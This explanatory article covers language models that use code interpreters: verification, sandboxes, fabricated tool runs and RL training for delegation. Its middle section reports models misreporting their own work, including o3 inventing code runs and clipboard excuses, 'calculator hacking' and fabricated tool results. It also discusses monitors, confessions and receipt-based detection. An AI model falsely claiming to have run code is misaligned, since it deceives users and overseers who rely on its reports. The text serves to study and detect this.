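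Worked examples recovered much of the lost accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had each model attempt five training problems several times. They showed each of the better solutions to the model to see whether it helped with the other four problems, then put the two most helpful ones in the prompt. Qwen3-30B recovered to 87.4% on Countdown, still below its score when reasoning in words. DeepSeek V3 averaged 39.6% over eight tasks in words, 47.3% with the loop without examples, and 67.2% with the two examples. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model built from V3 by expensive training, averaged 54.7%. On problems from the AIME contest, however, R1 was still far ahead, scoring 70.6% against 40.0% for V3 with code and the two examples.

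Alternation makes the model read more text than a single program does, because every program and every output is added to what it reads on the next turn. It usually fails because the model only responds to errors it can notice. An error message is obvious, but a wrong answer can look plausible, as 30.0 does for Kody's age. When Gou and colleagues examined 100 failures of their trained models by hand, 38% came from faulty reasoning, the largest group, and 21% came from misread diagrams. In another 18%, the program had a syntax error or crashed, and the model could not fix it after several attempts.

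### Using code to check the answer

To catch a wrong program that runs, a model can write a second program that tests the first one's answer. For the age problem, it could put the answer back into the original statement:

```python
kody_now = 30
print((kody_now - 4) * 2 == 60 - 4)
```

This prints `False`, because four years ago Kody would have been 26 and Mohamed 56. The result shows that something is wrong, so the model can start again.

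Zhou and colleagues got GPT-4 Code Interpreter to do this by asking it in the prompt to verify its answer using code. If the check returns *True*, the model gives its answer, and if it returns *False*, the model revises the solution and checks again. If the model can't find a way to test the answer, it reports *Uncertain* and gives the answer anyway. Accuracy on MATH rose from 69.69% to 73.54%. With verification in words instead, accuracy was 69.29%, slightly lower than with no check. Rereading one's own argument seems to be a poor way to test it, whereas running a program can produce a result the model didn't expect.

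The gain depended on the subject. Accuracy rose from 77.2% to 85.6% in number theory, where a program can often test a candidate answer directly, but only from 53.4% to 54.0% in geometry.

The verdicts are also useful for choosing between several attempts. Zhou and colleagues had the model solve each problem 16 times and gave each candidate answer $a$ the score

$$\text{Score}(a) = \sum_{v} w_v \cdot \#\{\,i : a_i = a,\ v_i = v\,\}$$

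where $a_i$ is the answer from attempt $i$, $v_i$ is its verdict, and $w_v$ is a weight that is highest for *True* and lowest for *False*. Suppose the weights are 1 for *True*, 0.5 for *Uncertain* and 0.2 for *False*. If three attempts at the age problem give 30 and fail their checks, and two give 32 and pass, then 30 scores 0.6 and 32 scores 2. A simple majority would have chosen 30.

Weighted voting raised the model's score on MATH to 84.32%. A simple majority vote, which ignores the verdicts, would have produced some of that gain, but Zhou and colleagues report that weighted voting was consistently better. It requires 16 solutions instead of one, each with at least one extra program.

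A check won't catch a mistake that it repeats. If the model has misread the problem as saying that Kody is half Mohamed's age now, it may well test whether `30 * 2 == 60`, which prints `True`. This was fairly rare on MATH, where 95.88% of the answers that passed were correct, though that figure is for one model on one set of problems. A check is most informative when it starts from the original problem statement and uses a different method, such as substitution, instead of reusing the first program's formulas.

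Stronger models seem to check their work more without being prompted. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found more verification and backtracking in the code reasoning of better-performing models. This is a correlation, and prompting for the behaviour had limited effect. When the researchers appended words typical of good code reasoning to a model's output, the model improved at math, ordering and optimization but little elsewhere.

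### Giving the model a whole computer

More recent designs give the model a machine with files, a command line and often the internet. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a basic version helps, without the features that commercial agents add. Its system, LLM-in-Sandbox, runs Ubuntu Linux in a container with Python and a few scientific libraries. The model has three tools: `bash` runs any command, including one that installs software, `file_editor` creates, views and edits files, and `finish` ends the task.

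On each turn the model makes one tool call and receives the result. The prompt includes instructions to calculate with programs rather than in words and to explore freely. The model must write its final answer to a file, so the answer stays separate from notes and failed attempts.

The tasks were unrelated to software development. The table shows how many percentage points each model's score changed when it worked in the sandbox instead of answering directly.

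| Model | Math | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
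| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

The six larger models improved in 32 of 36 comparisons. Math and physics scores rose for all six, but the gains in following instructions show a less obvious use of code. One task was to write three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. The sentences in one model's first attempt had 90, 95 and 91 characters, and two of them shared the word "the". The model then wrote a program that combined sentence templates and found 363 sets that met both conditions.

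Some of the gains come from internet access rather than calculation. In a chemistry task that gave only compound names, a model tried a chemistry package that wouldn't load, then installed Java and a library that turns chemical names into molecular structures. A model with internet access might also find the answers to a published test, so Cheng, Huang and colleagues reworded the problems and read a sample of the trajectories.

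Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, mostly got worse. It took 23.7 turns per task, nearly twice the other models' average, but calculation and work with files each occurred in fewer than 3% of its turns. Cheng, Huang and colleagues say that it "wanders". Training in the sandbox later corrected much of this.

Whether the sandbox saves tokens depends heavily on the task. It does with long documents, because the model can search the files and read only the relevant passages. Qwen3-Coder's consumption on these fell from about 103,000 tokens per question to 13,000, though its accuracy also slipped slightly. Averaged over all six kinds of task, the four models that Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured used between 0.49 and 0.84 times as many tokens with the sandbox as without it, but the saving came entirely from the long documents. On the other five kinds of task, DeepSeek's consumption rose from about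 6,300 tokens per question to 15,400. Running the commands took less than 4% of the total time, and nearly all the waiting was for the model.

*Recursive Language Models* (2025) goes further with long inputs and lets the program call the model. The software stores the user's whole prompt as a variable in a Python session that persists between turns. The main model doesn't read it directly. It writes code to look at parts of the text, and that code can pass a part to another call of a language model and keep the reply. With the report split into a list named `parts`, the model might write:

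```python
fines = [llm_query("List every fine in this text: " + p) for p in parts]
```

The main model receives only what its code prints, and the software truncates long output so that it doesn't fill the model's input. In the version that *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) tests, the limit is 20,000 characters per block of code. Each call to the second model can take about 500,000 characters. The prompt instructs the main model to examine the stored text before it answers and to pass long passages to `llm_query` instead of printing them.

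The loop over `parts` will visit every part once and keep every reply, but each reply is a language model's reading of a passage and can be wrong. If one call misses a fine, the program will add up the rest correctly and print a total that is too low.

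## Telling a real execution from an invented one

A model benefits from an interpreter only if the code runs. Suppose a model answers the multiplication from the first example with "I ran this in Python and got 452,009,544." It can generate that sentence without making a tool call. This product is 100 too low, so a reader who checks it will become suspicious. But the model could also work out the right product in words and still falsely claim to have run the code.

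A model fabricates execution when it claims to have run code, or to be reporting the code's output, but no code ran. This can do harm even if the answer is correct, because people reasonably trust a computed number more than an estimate and may not check it.

### Transluce's tests of o3

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no code tool, and published the results in April 2025 as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues). Human testers and automated investigators, which are language models instructed to draw out a particular behaviour, held more than 1,000 conversations with o3. Transluce then searched the transcripts for surprising behaviour and found 71 in which o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and to have copied the results into its answer.

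A user asked o3 for a random prime number. o3 gave a long number and claimed strong statistical evidence that it was prime. When the user pressed for details, o3 claimed to have tested the number with SymPy, an algebra library, and displayed the program's supposed output, including its running time. The number was divisible by 3. When the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a typing error. It then claimed that it had generated a real prime but lost it through a clipboard glitch, and could not recover the prime because it had closed the interpreter.

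A real SymPy test of that number would have returned `False` because it is divisible by 3, so the displayed output was wrong. The story about the clipboard was also false, because o3 had no interpreter to close. The wrong output alone doesn't disprove that story, since o3 could in principle have tested one number and pasted another. A user who didn't know which tools the model had could not have told from the conversation alone whether the story was true.

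Transluce found similar claims from o1 and o3-mini, two earlier OpenAI reasoning models. OpenAI's o-series models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than its GPT-series models. The 71 transcripts show how some 2025 models behaved without a code tool. They don't measure how often false claims occur in ordinary use, because the investigators were looking for such claims and the o3 that OpenAI released could run Python.

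### Claims that look similar

A model can simulate a program without deceiving anyone. In *Chain of Code* (2023), by Li, Liang and colleagues, a model writes a program that mixes ordinary Python with steps that need judgment. To count the fruits in a shopping list, for example, the program might call `is_fruit("peach")`, an undefined function. Python runs every line it can. When a line fails, the language model predicts what the program's variables should contain after that line, and Python continues from there. This method scored 84% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, 12 percentage points more than a chain of thought. The software records which values the model guessed, and nobody presents them as the interpreter's output. Tong and colleagues' traced programs, which models worked through in words, are also openly simulated.

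A model can explain its mental arithmetic incorrectly without fabricating an execution. In Anthropic's study, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku incorrectly claimed that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. Nothing in the study suggests that the model had a more accurate account and withheld it. The surrounding software's execution log can show whether a model ran Python, but no log could have exposed Haiku's error, because its claim was about a process inside the model.

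Researchers also use "hallucinated tool call" for a different problem. In *StateMirror* (2026), it means a call that a coding agent really makes but bases on a false assumption about its environment. The study found at least one such call in 43.9% of 4,398 coding runs, but that figure does not measure how often models invent executions.

### What later studies measured

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken. OpenAI compared o3 with GPT-5's reasoning model on tasks that neither model could complete as asked. When the browsing tools were broken, 61% of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 11% of GPT-5's. On coding tasks with an obstacle such as missing network access, the rates were 47% and 17%.

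OpenAI also used a monitor to check the models' chains of thought for deception in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. These figures cover every kind of deception, some of it minor, so invented code runs can account for only part of them. On OpenAI's own test set, the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive responses, and 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive. In its later safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stressed the need for auditing methods that examine more than the chain of thought.

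*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examines something closer to fabricated execution. Thirteen models answered questions using simulated tools for tasks such as checking the weather and managing a calendar. Gurram counted the runs in which the model reported a tool's result although the logs contained no tool output. The rate was zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are probably underestimates, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model judge identified. All thirteen models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

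People who see only the answer have trouble spotting an invented execution. Three annotators marked 100 of Gurram's runs as correct or incorrect without seeing the right values. Their majority verdict differed from the log-based check in 18 runs, and in eight of those the model had described a plausible result without calling a tool.

Models also invent results after a real call that returns nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as account balances in fictional company systems, and made every lookup fail. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or withheld the value with a false excuse, such as a lack of permission. Overall, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. The rate was zero when the tool returned an error status and 45.3% when it reported success but the value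 was blacked out.

An interpreter can return the same kind of misleading success when a program never prints its result, because the output is empty and the return code is zero. Sethi and colleagues tested lookups rather than Python, but when their tool reported success and returned no data, 8.1% of responses were dishonest. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) also finds that the most harmful failures return a plausible fragment that the agent doesn't question. Most of the fabrications occurred in runs where the agent had retried the failed call at most once, so repeated failure doesn't explain most of them.

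In a newer variant, the model makes a real tool call but gives a false impression of what the call did. OpenAI's researchers call it "calculator hacking": the model uses a web tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. It appeared in GPT-5.1. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found it in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses in ChatGPT. They had forecast 1.7 per 100,000 by having the new model continue older conversations. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so a developer may underestimate the problem if its tests don't reproduce the tools accurately.

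### Why a model might invent a run

Transluce offered several explanations for o3's behaviour but could not test them without access to OpenAI's training. One is that reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers and so encouraged guessing. Under the score that Payoungkhamdee and colleagues use, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1, including an honest admission that the model can't do the calculation. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns on average

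$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1$$

which is more than −1 whenever $p$ is above zero. This explains why a model would guess, but not why it would claim to have run code. For that, the claim itself would also have to bring a benefit, for example because a grader that can't see the tool log finds it convincing.

Some evidence from other models suggests that rewards play a role. In a passage quoted by a forum user, Jayjader, OpenAI traces calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The faulty reward produced a false impression about tool use, although the model did make a call. OpenAI also gave GPT-5 impossible tasks during training and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them, and its deception rates were lower than o3's. But the two models differ in many other ways, and even if the new rewards caused the whole improvement,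 the old ones may not have caused the problem.

Another possible cause is that a model was trained with tools and then used without them. OpenAI trained o3 to use tools, including Python, but the version that Transluce tested had none. In training, o3 might regularly have answered requests for a large prime by running a program and reporting the result, and it could repeat that pattern when it cannot run one. Simulating a program in words may also have helped it solve some training problems. This explanation is a conjecture, but a developer could test it by training two copies of a model, one with an interpreter and one without, and comparing how they behave when neither has one.

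Transluce also noted that the software discards an o-series model's chain of thought before the next turn. If a user then asks how the model found a prime, the model can read its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it, so it may invent a plausible account. These models did work this way, but the effect on fabrication is unproven. Missing reasoning would explain the increasingly elaborate excuses in the prime-number conversation better than it would explain a false claim in a first answer, which the model writes while its reasoning is still available. It also doesn't explain why the model wouldn't just say that it has no record.

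Finally, models learn from text by programmers who own laptops and commonly write "I ran this on my machine" or blame mistakes on typing or the clipboard. Imitating such text could explain the human details in o3's claims. OpenAI also lists deceptive text in the training data as one possible source of deception. But imitation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the GPT-series models presumably learned from similar text and made such claims less often.

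The best-documented cause of invented executions lies partly in the software that runs the model. Gou and colleagues' software paused the model where a tool's real output belonged, but Gurram's did not. A model could therefore write a tool request and a final answer in one response, and the software would accept the answer without running the request. This happened in 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs that Gurram examined in which no tool ran. In those 462 runs, the model wrote its own prediction of the tool's output.

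Switching from Gurram's text format to the model's built-in tool-calling format raised the share of runs in which Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls from 61% to 93.5%. Training can also make real calls more likely. But a missing pause can't explain Transluce's transcripts, because o3 had no code tool to call.

### Checking the claim against a record

When code runs, the software that runs it can record the program, its output and the return code. To check an answer, a second program finds each claim about a tool call, looks for a matching call in the record, and compares the reported result with the recorded one. If there is no matching call, the claim is false.

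The record must be kept where the model can't alter it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software creates a receipt for every call, with the tool's name, the time, and digital fingerprints of the input and output. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives, so the model can't forge one for a call that didn't happen. The model is asked to attach a receipt number to each factual claim, and the software looks up the number. If the model leaves the numbers out, which happened in roughly 8 to 15% of responses, the software treats the whole response as unsupported.

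In Basu's tests, this caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of misreported counts, and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. But Basu had planted the errors, for instance by inserting a reference to a call number that didn't exist. Real fabrications may be harder to catch, because a sentence like "I checked this on my laptop" contains no call number to look up. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) also checks the wording of the reply. Any claim to have changed something must match a signed receipt from the current turn before the user sees the reply. The receipts also distinguish a call that the software refused to run from one that ran and failed.

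Matching ordinary sentences to a log is the difficult part. Gurram tried a simple rule that withheld an answer if it contained a number missing from every tool result. The rule stopped 62 answers, but only 24% of them were wrong, a lower share than among answers in general. It had flagged list numbers and parts of dates as invented results. A log check can also pass a bad answer that agrees with the tool's output. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, the monitor largely missed answers that agents built on truncated data, because those answers matched what the agents had received.

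Where there is no log, someone can run the code again. For the false product at the start of this section, one line is enough:

```python
print(48271 * 9364 == 452009544)
```

This prints `False`. Basu recommends the same approach for autonomous agents whose individual tool calls the software can't record. It works when a program gives the same output every time. Programs that use random numbers, the current time or a changing website may give a different result even if the original report was accurate. Fixing the seed, the value that determines the sequence of random numbers, solves the problem for programs that use them. A matching result shows that the answer is right but not that the model ran anything the first time, which may not matter to a user who only needs the product.

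An application can also show users the actual call, but the display must come from the software's record and look different from anything the model can write. In the prime-number conversation, o3 produced a convincing block of program output in its ordinary reply. If real runs always appear in a separate panel, users who know to look for the panel will know that nothing ran when it is missing.

Developers can also make it easier for the model to report a failure. When Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt requiring the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered, dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. None of the nine widely used agent frameworks they examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. Since explicit error messages from the tool led to no dishonest responses, a developer could also have the interpreter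 return a warning when a program finishes without printing anything.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for getting a model to report on its own answer. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession, a second output that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. In training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it.

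*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might work even if the model can fool the judge. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick gets past the grader 50% of the time, so the trick earns more reward. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But the model can show exactly how the trick worked, and if the judge accepts that evidence more than 50% of the time, admitting the trick earns more reward than denying it.

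In one OpenAI experiment, a model made a claim much like an invented execution. Asked to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, it labelled them "(12)" and "(18)" without checking their lengths, and the labels misled a weak judge. During training, the judge got worse at catching bad answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its failures.

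OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. The average probability that it broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of failures it didn't confess would be higher. If it had misbehaved in 20% of answers, for example, it would have concealed or missed about one failure in five. The average also covers many kinds of misbehaviour, so it doesn't measure how often the model would admit to inventing a code run.

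OpenAI describes its confession method as a proof of concept, and it reveals bad behaviour without preventing it. Most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed a mistake. A model could therefore fail to confess a fabricated execution if it has lost its record of what it did and treats its own earlier claim as true. Barak and colleagues also found that results got worse on one test of deliberate underperformance, where the model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. Because a confession follows a fixed structure, it may also omit problems that nobody thought to ask about. Confessions are therefore most useful for behaviour that leaves no trace in a log, such as guessing a word count. If a model claims to have run Python, the software's own record is better evidence.

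## Training a model to hand over calculation

A prompt can give a model access to an interpreter, but some models don't use it and others do worse with it. Training can change this. A model trained on a lot of code can already turn "48,271 times 9,364" into `48271 * 9364`, but it has to learn when doing so is worthwhile. The interpreter returns the correct product, which makes a correct final answer more likely. A program can then compare the final answer with a known one, so that training can reward the attempts that got it right.

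Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, suggest that reasoning models don't learn to hand over calculation by themselves because developers teach tool use and long reasoning with separate sets of examples. A model trained this way may call a tool while it writes its answer, but not while it is thinking.

### Annotated sums and Toolformer

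The calculator annotations in GSM8K were an early way to teach delegation by example. Cobbe and colleagues added them to the solutions using a mixture of fixed rules and a fine-tuned model (a model given further training on chosen examples), rather than asking people to write them. The annotations were almost never wrong, but the process often skipped lines that it could have annotated. A model trained on such text learns to copy both the calculator calls and the omissions. The method doesn't test whether a call was useful.

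In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) added a test of whether each tool call was useful. They used GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools, including a calculator for the four basic operations. They prompted the model with a few examples to propose calls at many points in ordinary web text. Software then executed the calls and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict.

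The filter uses the model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next. For a call at position $i$ in a text $x$, the loss is

$$L_i(z) = -\sum_{j \ge i} w_{j-i}\,\log p(x_j \mid z,\, x_{1:j-1})$$

where $z$ is whatever the software places in front of the text, and the weights $w$ shrink to zero after five tokens. $L_i^{+}$ is the loss when $z$ holds the call and its result. $L_i^{-}$ is the smaller of the losses with no call at all and with a call but no result. The filter keeps a call if

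$$L_i^{-} - L_i^{+} \ge \tau_f$$

so the result has to lower the loss by at least the margin $\tau_f$.

One Toolformer example reads "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." The call before "29%" divides 400 by 1,400 and returns 0.29. Suppose this result raises the probability the model gives "29" from 10% to 80% and changes nothing else. The first token carries a third of the weight, so the loss falls by $\ln(8)/3 \approx 0.69$. That is enough to keep the call if the required margin is 0.5, but not if it is 1.

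Schick and colleagues looked for calculator calls only in texts with at least three numbers. They kept just 3,680 examples at a margin of 0.5, compared with 207,241 for Wikipedia searches, and 138 at a margin of 2. They then fine-tuned GPT-J on the same web text with the surviving calls inserted.

The filter needs no answer key, so it works on any text. But it scores a calculation by how much the result helps predict the next five tokens of text someone else wrote, so a result that matters only twenty steps later gets no credit. Web pages also probably contain few long calculations. Toolformer made at most one call per input, so it couldn't use one result to choose the next calculation.

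### Imitating recorded solutions

Gou and colleagues trained on complete solutions instead of single calls. They collected trajectories in their alternating format and fine-tuned other models to reproduce them. The model learns to predict each token of a recording from the tokens before it. Hwang and colleagues write the loss for this kind of training as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k m_k \log \pi(x_k \mid x_{<k})$$

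where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to token $x_k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the token counts towards the loss and 0 if it doesn't.

Imitation quickly teaches a model to open a code block and use the result, but it also passes on the teacher's habits. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, one on 16,000 trajectories from GPT-OSS-120B and the other on 16,000 from MiniMax-M2.7. The teachers were about equally accurate, but GPT-OSS wrote many short snippets and MiniMax wrote a few long programs. On BeyondAIME, the GPT-OSS student made 29.3 calls per problem and used 37,200 tokens, while the MiniMax student made 1.2 calls, used 68,300 tokens and was less accurate. Long programs give a small model more chances to make a mistake, and they think the MiniMax student then used its token budget on debugging.

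The choice of problems for the recordings also affects how well the student performs. Cheng and colleagues had the teacher attempt each problem with and without Python, and kept those on which Python helped substantially. A student trained on these scored 75.0% on HMMT 2025, a university-run contest for high-school students, compared with 69.6% for one trained on a random selection. The two sets were similarly difficult, so the gain probably comes from showing the student cases where code is worth writing.

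*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) argues that fine-tuning ties a model to the patterns in its training data, so it often fails to adjust its tool use to the difficulty of the problem. Fine-tuning can also harm a model that already reasons well. Li, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking on long solutions with tool calls inserted, keeping only the solutions that were correct. The model then made about 13 calls per problem on AIME 2024, and its score fell from 52.2% to 44.3%.

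### Rewarding the attempts that work

In reinforcement learning, the model learns when code helps through trial and error instead of by imitating recorded examples. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this as a shift from replicating fixed patterns to optimizing the end result.

One round begins with a problem whose answer the trainers know. The model attempts it several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. The interpreter runs the code in each attempt as the model goes along. A checking program then compares each final answer with the correct one and assigns a score. In the widely used method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the training software turns the score $r$ of each attempt $g$ into an advantage,

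$$A^{(g)} = \frac{r^{(g)} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation.

Suppose the model attempts 48,271 × 9,364 four times and gets it right once. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Attempt | What the model does | Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
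| 1 | Has Python multiply the two numbers | 452,009,644 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Multiplies in words and makes a slip | 452,009,544 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Works out 48,271 × 64 wrongly in words, then has Python add the parts | 452,009,544 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Misspells a function, gets an error message and guesses | 452,000,000 | 0 | −0.58 |

The software then changes the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

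$$\sum_g A^{(g)} \sum_k m_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k})$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points towards weights that make a token more likely. Each update moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Most versions limit how far one update can shift a token's probability.

Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the result. In the example, three attempts call Python, and their advantages add up to 1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58, or about +0.58. The one attempt that used only words has −0.58. Training on this group therefore nudges the model towards calling Python, even though two of the three attempts that called it failed. This sum is only a rough guide, because the attempts differ in length and wording, but over thousands of problems the habits that usually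 help become more common.

If attempt 2 had also been correct, the average would be 0.5 and the advantages +1, +1, −1 and −1. The advantages would add up to −1 for the calls and +1 for the attempt in words, so the same procedure would push the model away from Python. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to delegate only on problems where delegating works better than solving in words, which is a good reason to train on problems that are hard to solve in words.

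The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all right or all wrong, because every score equals the average, so a problem it never solves stays unsolved. In one run reported in *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) discarded such groups, which made up 60.7% of the total.

### Why the interpreter's output doesn't count

The text of attempt 1 contains the digits 452009644, which Python printed. The software sets $m_k$ to 0 for those tokens, which is called masking. Without masking, the update would make the model more likely to generate these digits itself after writing such a program. It would also make Python's sum in attempt 3 less likely, although Python correctly added the numbers it received.

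Li, Zou and Liu (2025) found in *ToRL* that masking made training much more stable, which they attribute to the model no longer trying to memorize particular outputs. The model still reads the output, and is still rewarded or penalized for what it writes next, such as whether it copies the nine digits correctly. Masking may matter less in fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned with and without it, found no significant difference, and left the output unmasked.

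### ReTool and ToRL

Two groups published results from this kind of training in spring 2025. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took written solutions to math problems, had a model replace hand calculations with code and its output, and discarded solutions with wrong final answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on two passes through this data, then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a score of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. They used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each score with a learned estimate instead of a group average. They ran each AIME problem 32 times and averaged the results.

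| Version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7% | not reported |
| Fine-tuned on solutions with code | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Fine-tuned and reinforced on text only, 1,080 steps | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Fine-tuned and reinforced with Python, 400 steps | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The last two rows start from the same model, and both include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the 27-point gap on AIME 2024 is mostly due to the interpreter. The gap combines the effects of training with Python and having it during the test. ReTool's best-known score, 72.5%, comes from a different starting model that already reasoned at length, so it doesn't belong in this comparison.

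Comparing step counts overstates the saving, because steps with tool calls take longer. In the ToRL experiments, a training step took 118 seconds without tool calls and 237 seconds with up to one call per response. At that rate, 400 steps with Python would take about as long as 800 without it, which is still fewer than 1,080.

ReTool's use of code also changed during training. By the end, 98% of responses contained code, the average amount of code had grown almost fivefold, and it appeared earlier in the response. Responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, as programs replaced long calculations. The model also began to repair failed programs. In one example, it called a function it had not defined in that block, received an error message, and rewrote the program to include the definition. The fine-tuning data contained no explicit examples of such repairs, but the model's earlier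 training on code probably included plenty of debugging.

Li, Zou and Liu skipped the fine-tuning and applied GRPO directly to the base versions of Qwen2.5-Math, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The models made 16 attempts at each problem, with one code call allowed per attempt. They trained on 28,740 competition questions, drawn from a pool of 75,149 after removing proofs and anything a program couldn't mark reliably. The share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 steps, and more of the code ran without errors.

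The 7B model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, about 14 points (four problems) higher than the same model trained with reinforcement learning but without a tool. The paper gives the model's average over five benchmarks as 62.1%, but the five scores it lists average 56.1%.

Li and colleagues also tested adding a penalty of 0.5 to the reward for code that fails to run, but it didn't improve accuracy. They suspect the penalty encourages the model to write very simple programs, which rarely crash but also solve less. Feng and colleagues left any such term out of their reward to avoid rewarding the wrong thing. Allowing two calls instead of one raised the smaller model's average by about two points, but each training step took 288 seconds.

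### Getting a reasoning model to start

ToRL works because the untrained model already writes code in 40% of its attempts. Qwen's thinking models write almost none, and training that compares attempts cannot favour code calls if no attempt contains one. When Li, Xu and colleagues applied ToRL's method to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, its AIME 2024 score rose from 52.2% to 71.3% because it got better at reasoning in words, but it still made no code calls.

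Li, Xu and colleagues solve this by inserting calls to the interpreter into the model's attempts. The model first writes two ordinary solutions. The software then looks for places, just after a clause ends, where the model is most uncertain about how to continue. It inserts a short hint there, ending with the marker that opens a code block, so the model has to write a program. The interpreter runs the program, and the model continues from the result. Each insertion produces two new continuations, so after three insertions there are eight solutions, with some beginnings shared between them. After training, the model no longer needs the hints.

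The tree also allows finer credit than GRPO. The value $r(s)$ of a passage $s$ is the share of solutions passing through it that end correctly, and its advantage is

$$A(s) = \bigl[r(s) - r(\text{root})\bigr] + \bigl[r(s) - r(\text{parent})\bigr]$$

where the root covers all eight solutions, and the parent is the passage just before $s$. Suppose half of the eight are correct. One opening passage leads to three endings, of which the two with code are correct and the one in words is wrong, so the opening has a value of 2/3. Each ending with code then gets (1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.67), or about +0.83, and the ending in words gets about −1.17. The shared opening gets +0.33, although one of its endings failed. GRPO would have given the opening the failed attempt's negative advantage in one case and the positive advantage in the other two.

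After training on 2,795 hard problems, the model made about 11 tool calls per AIME 2024 problem and scored 73.5%. The same model, trained on the same problems with text-only reinforcement learning, scored 69.2%. On AIME 2025, the scores were 65.6% with the tool and 61.5% without it. The two training runs also used different algorithms, so the tool may not account for the whole difference. On AIME 2024, the tool-using model scored only two points higher, or less than one problem, than the model that made no calls after training with ToRL's method.

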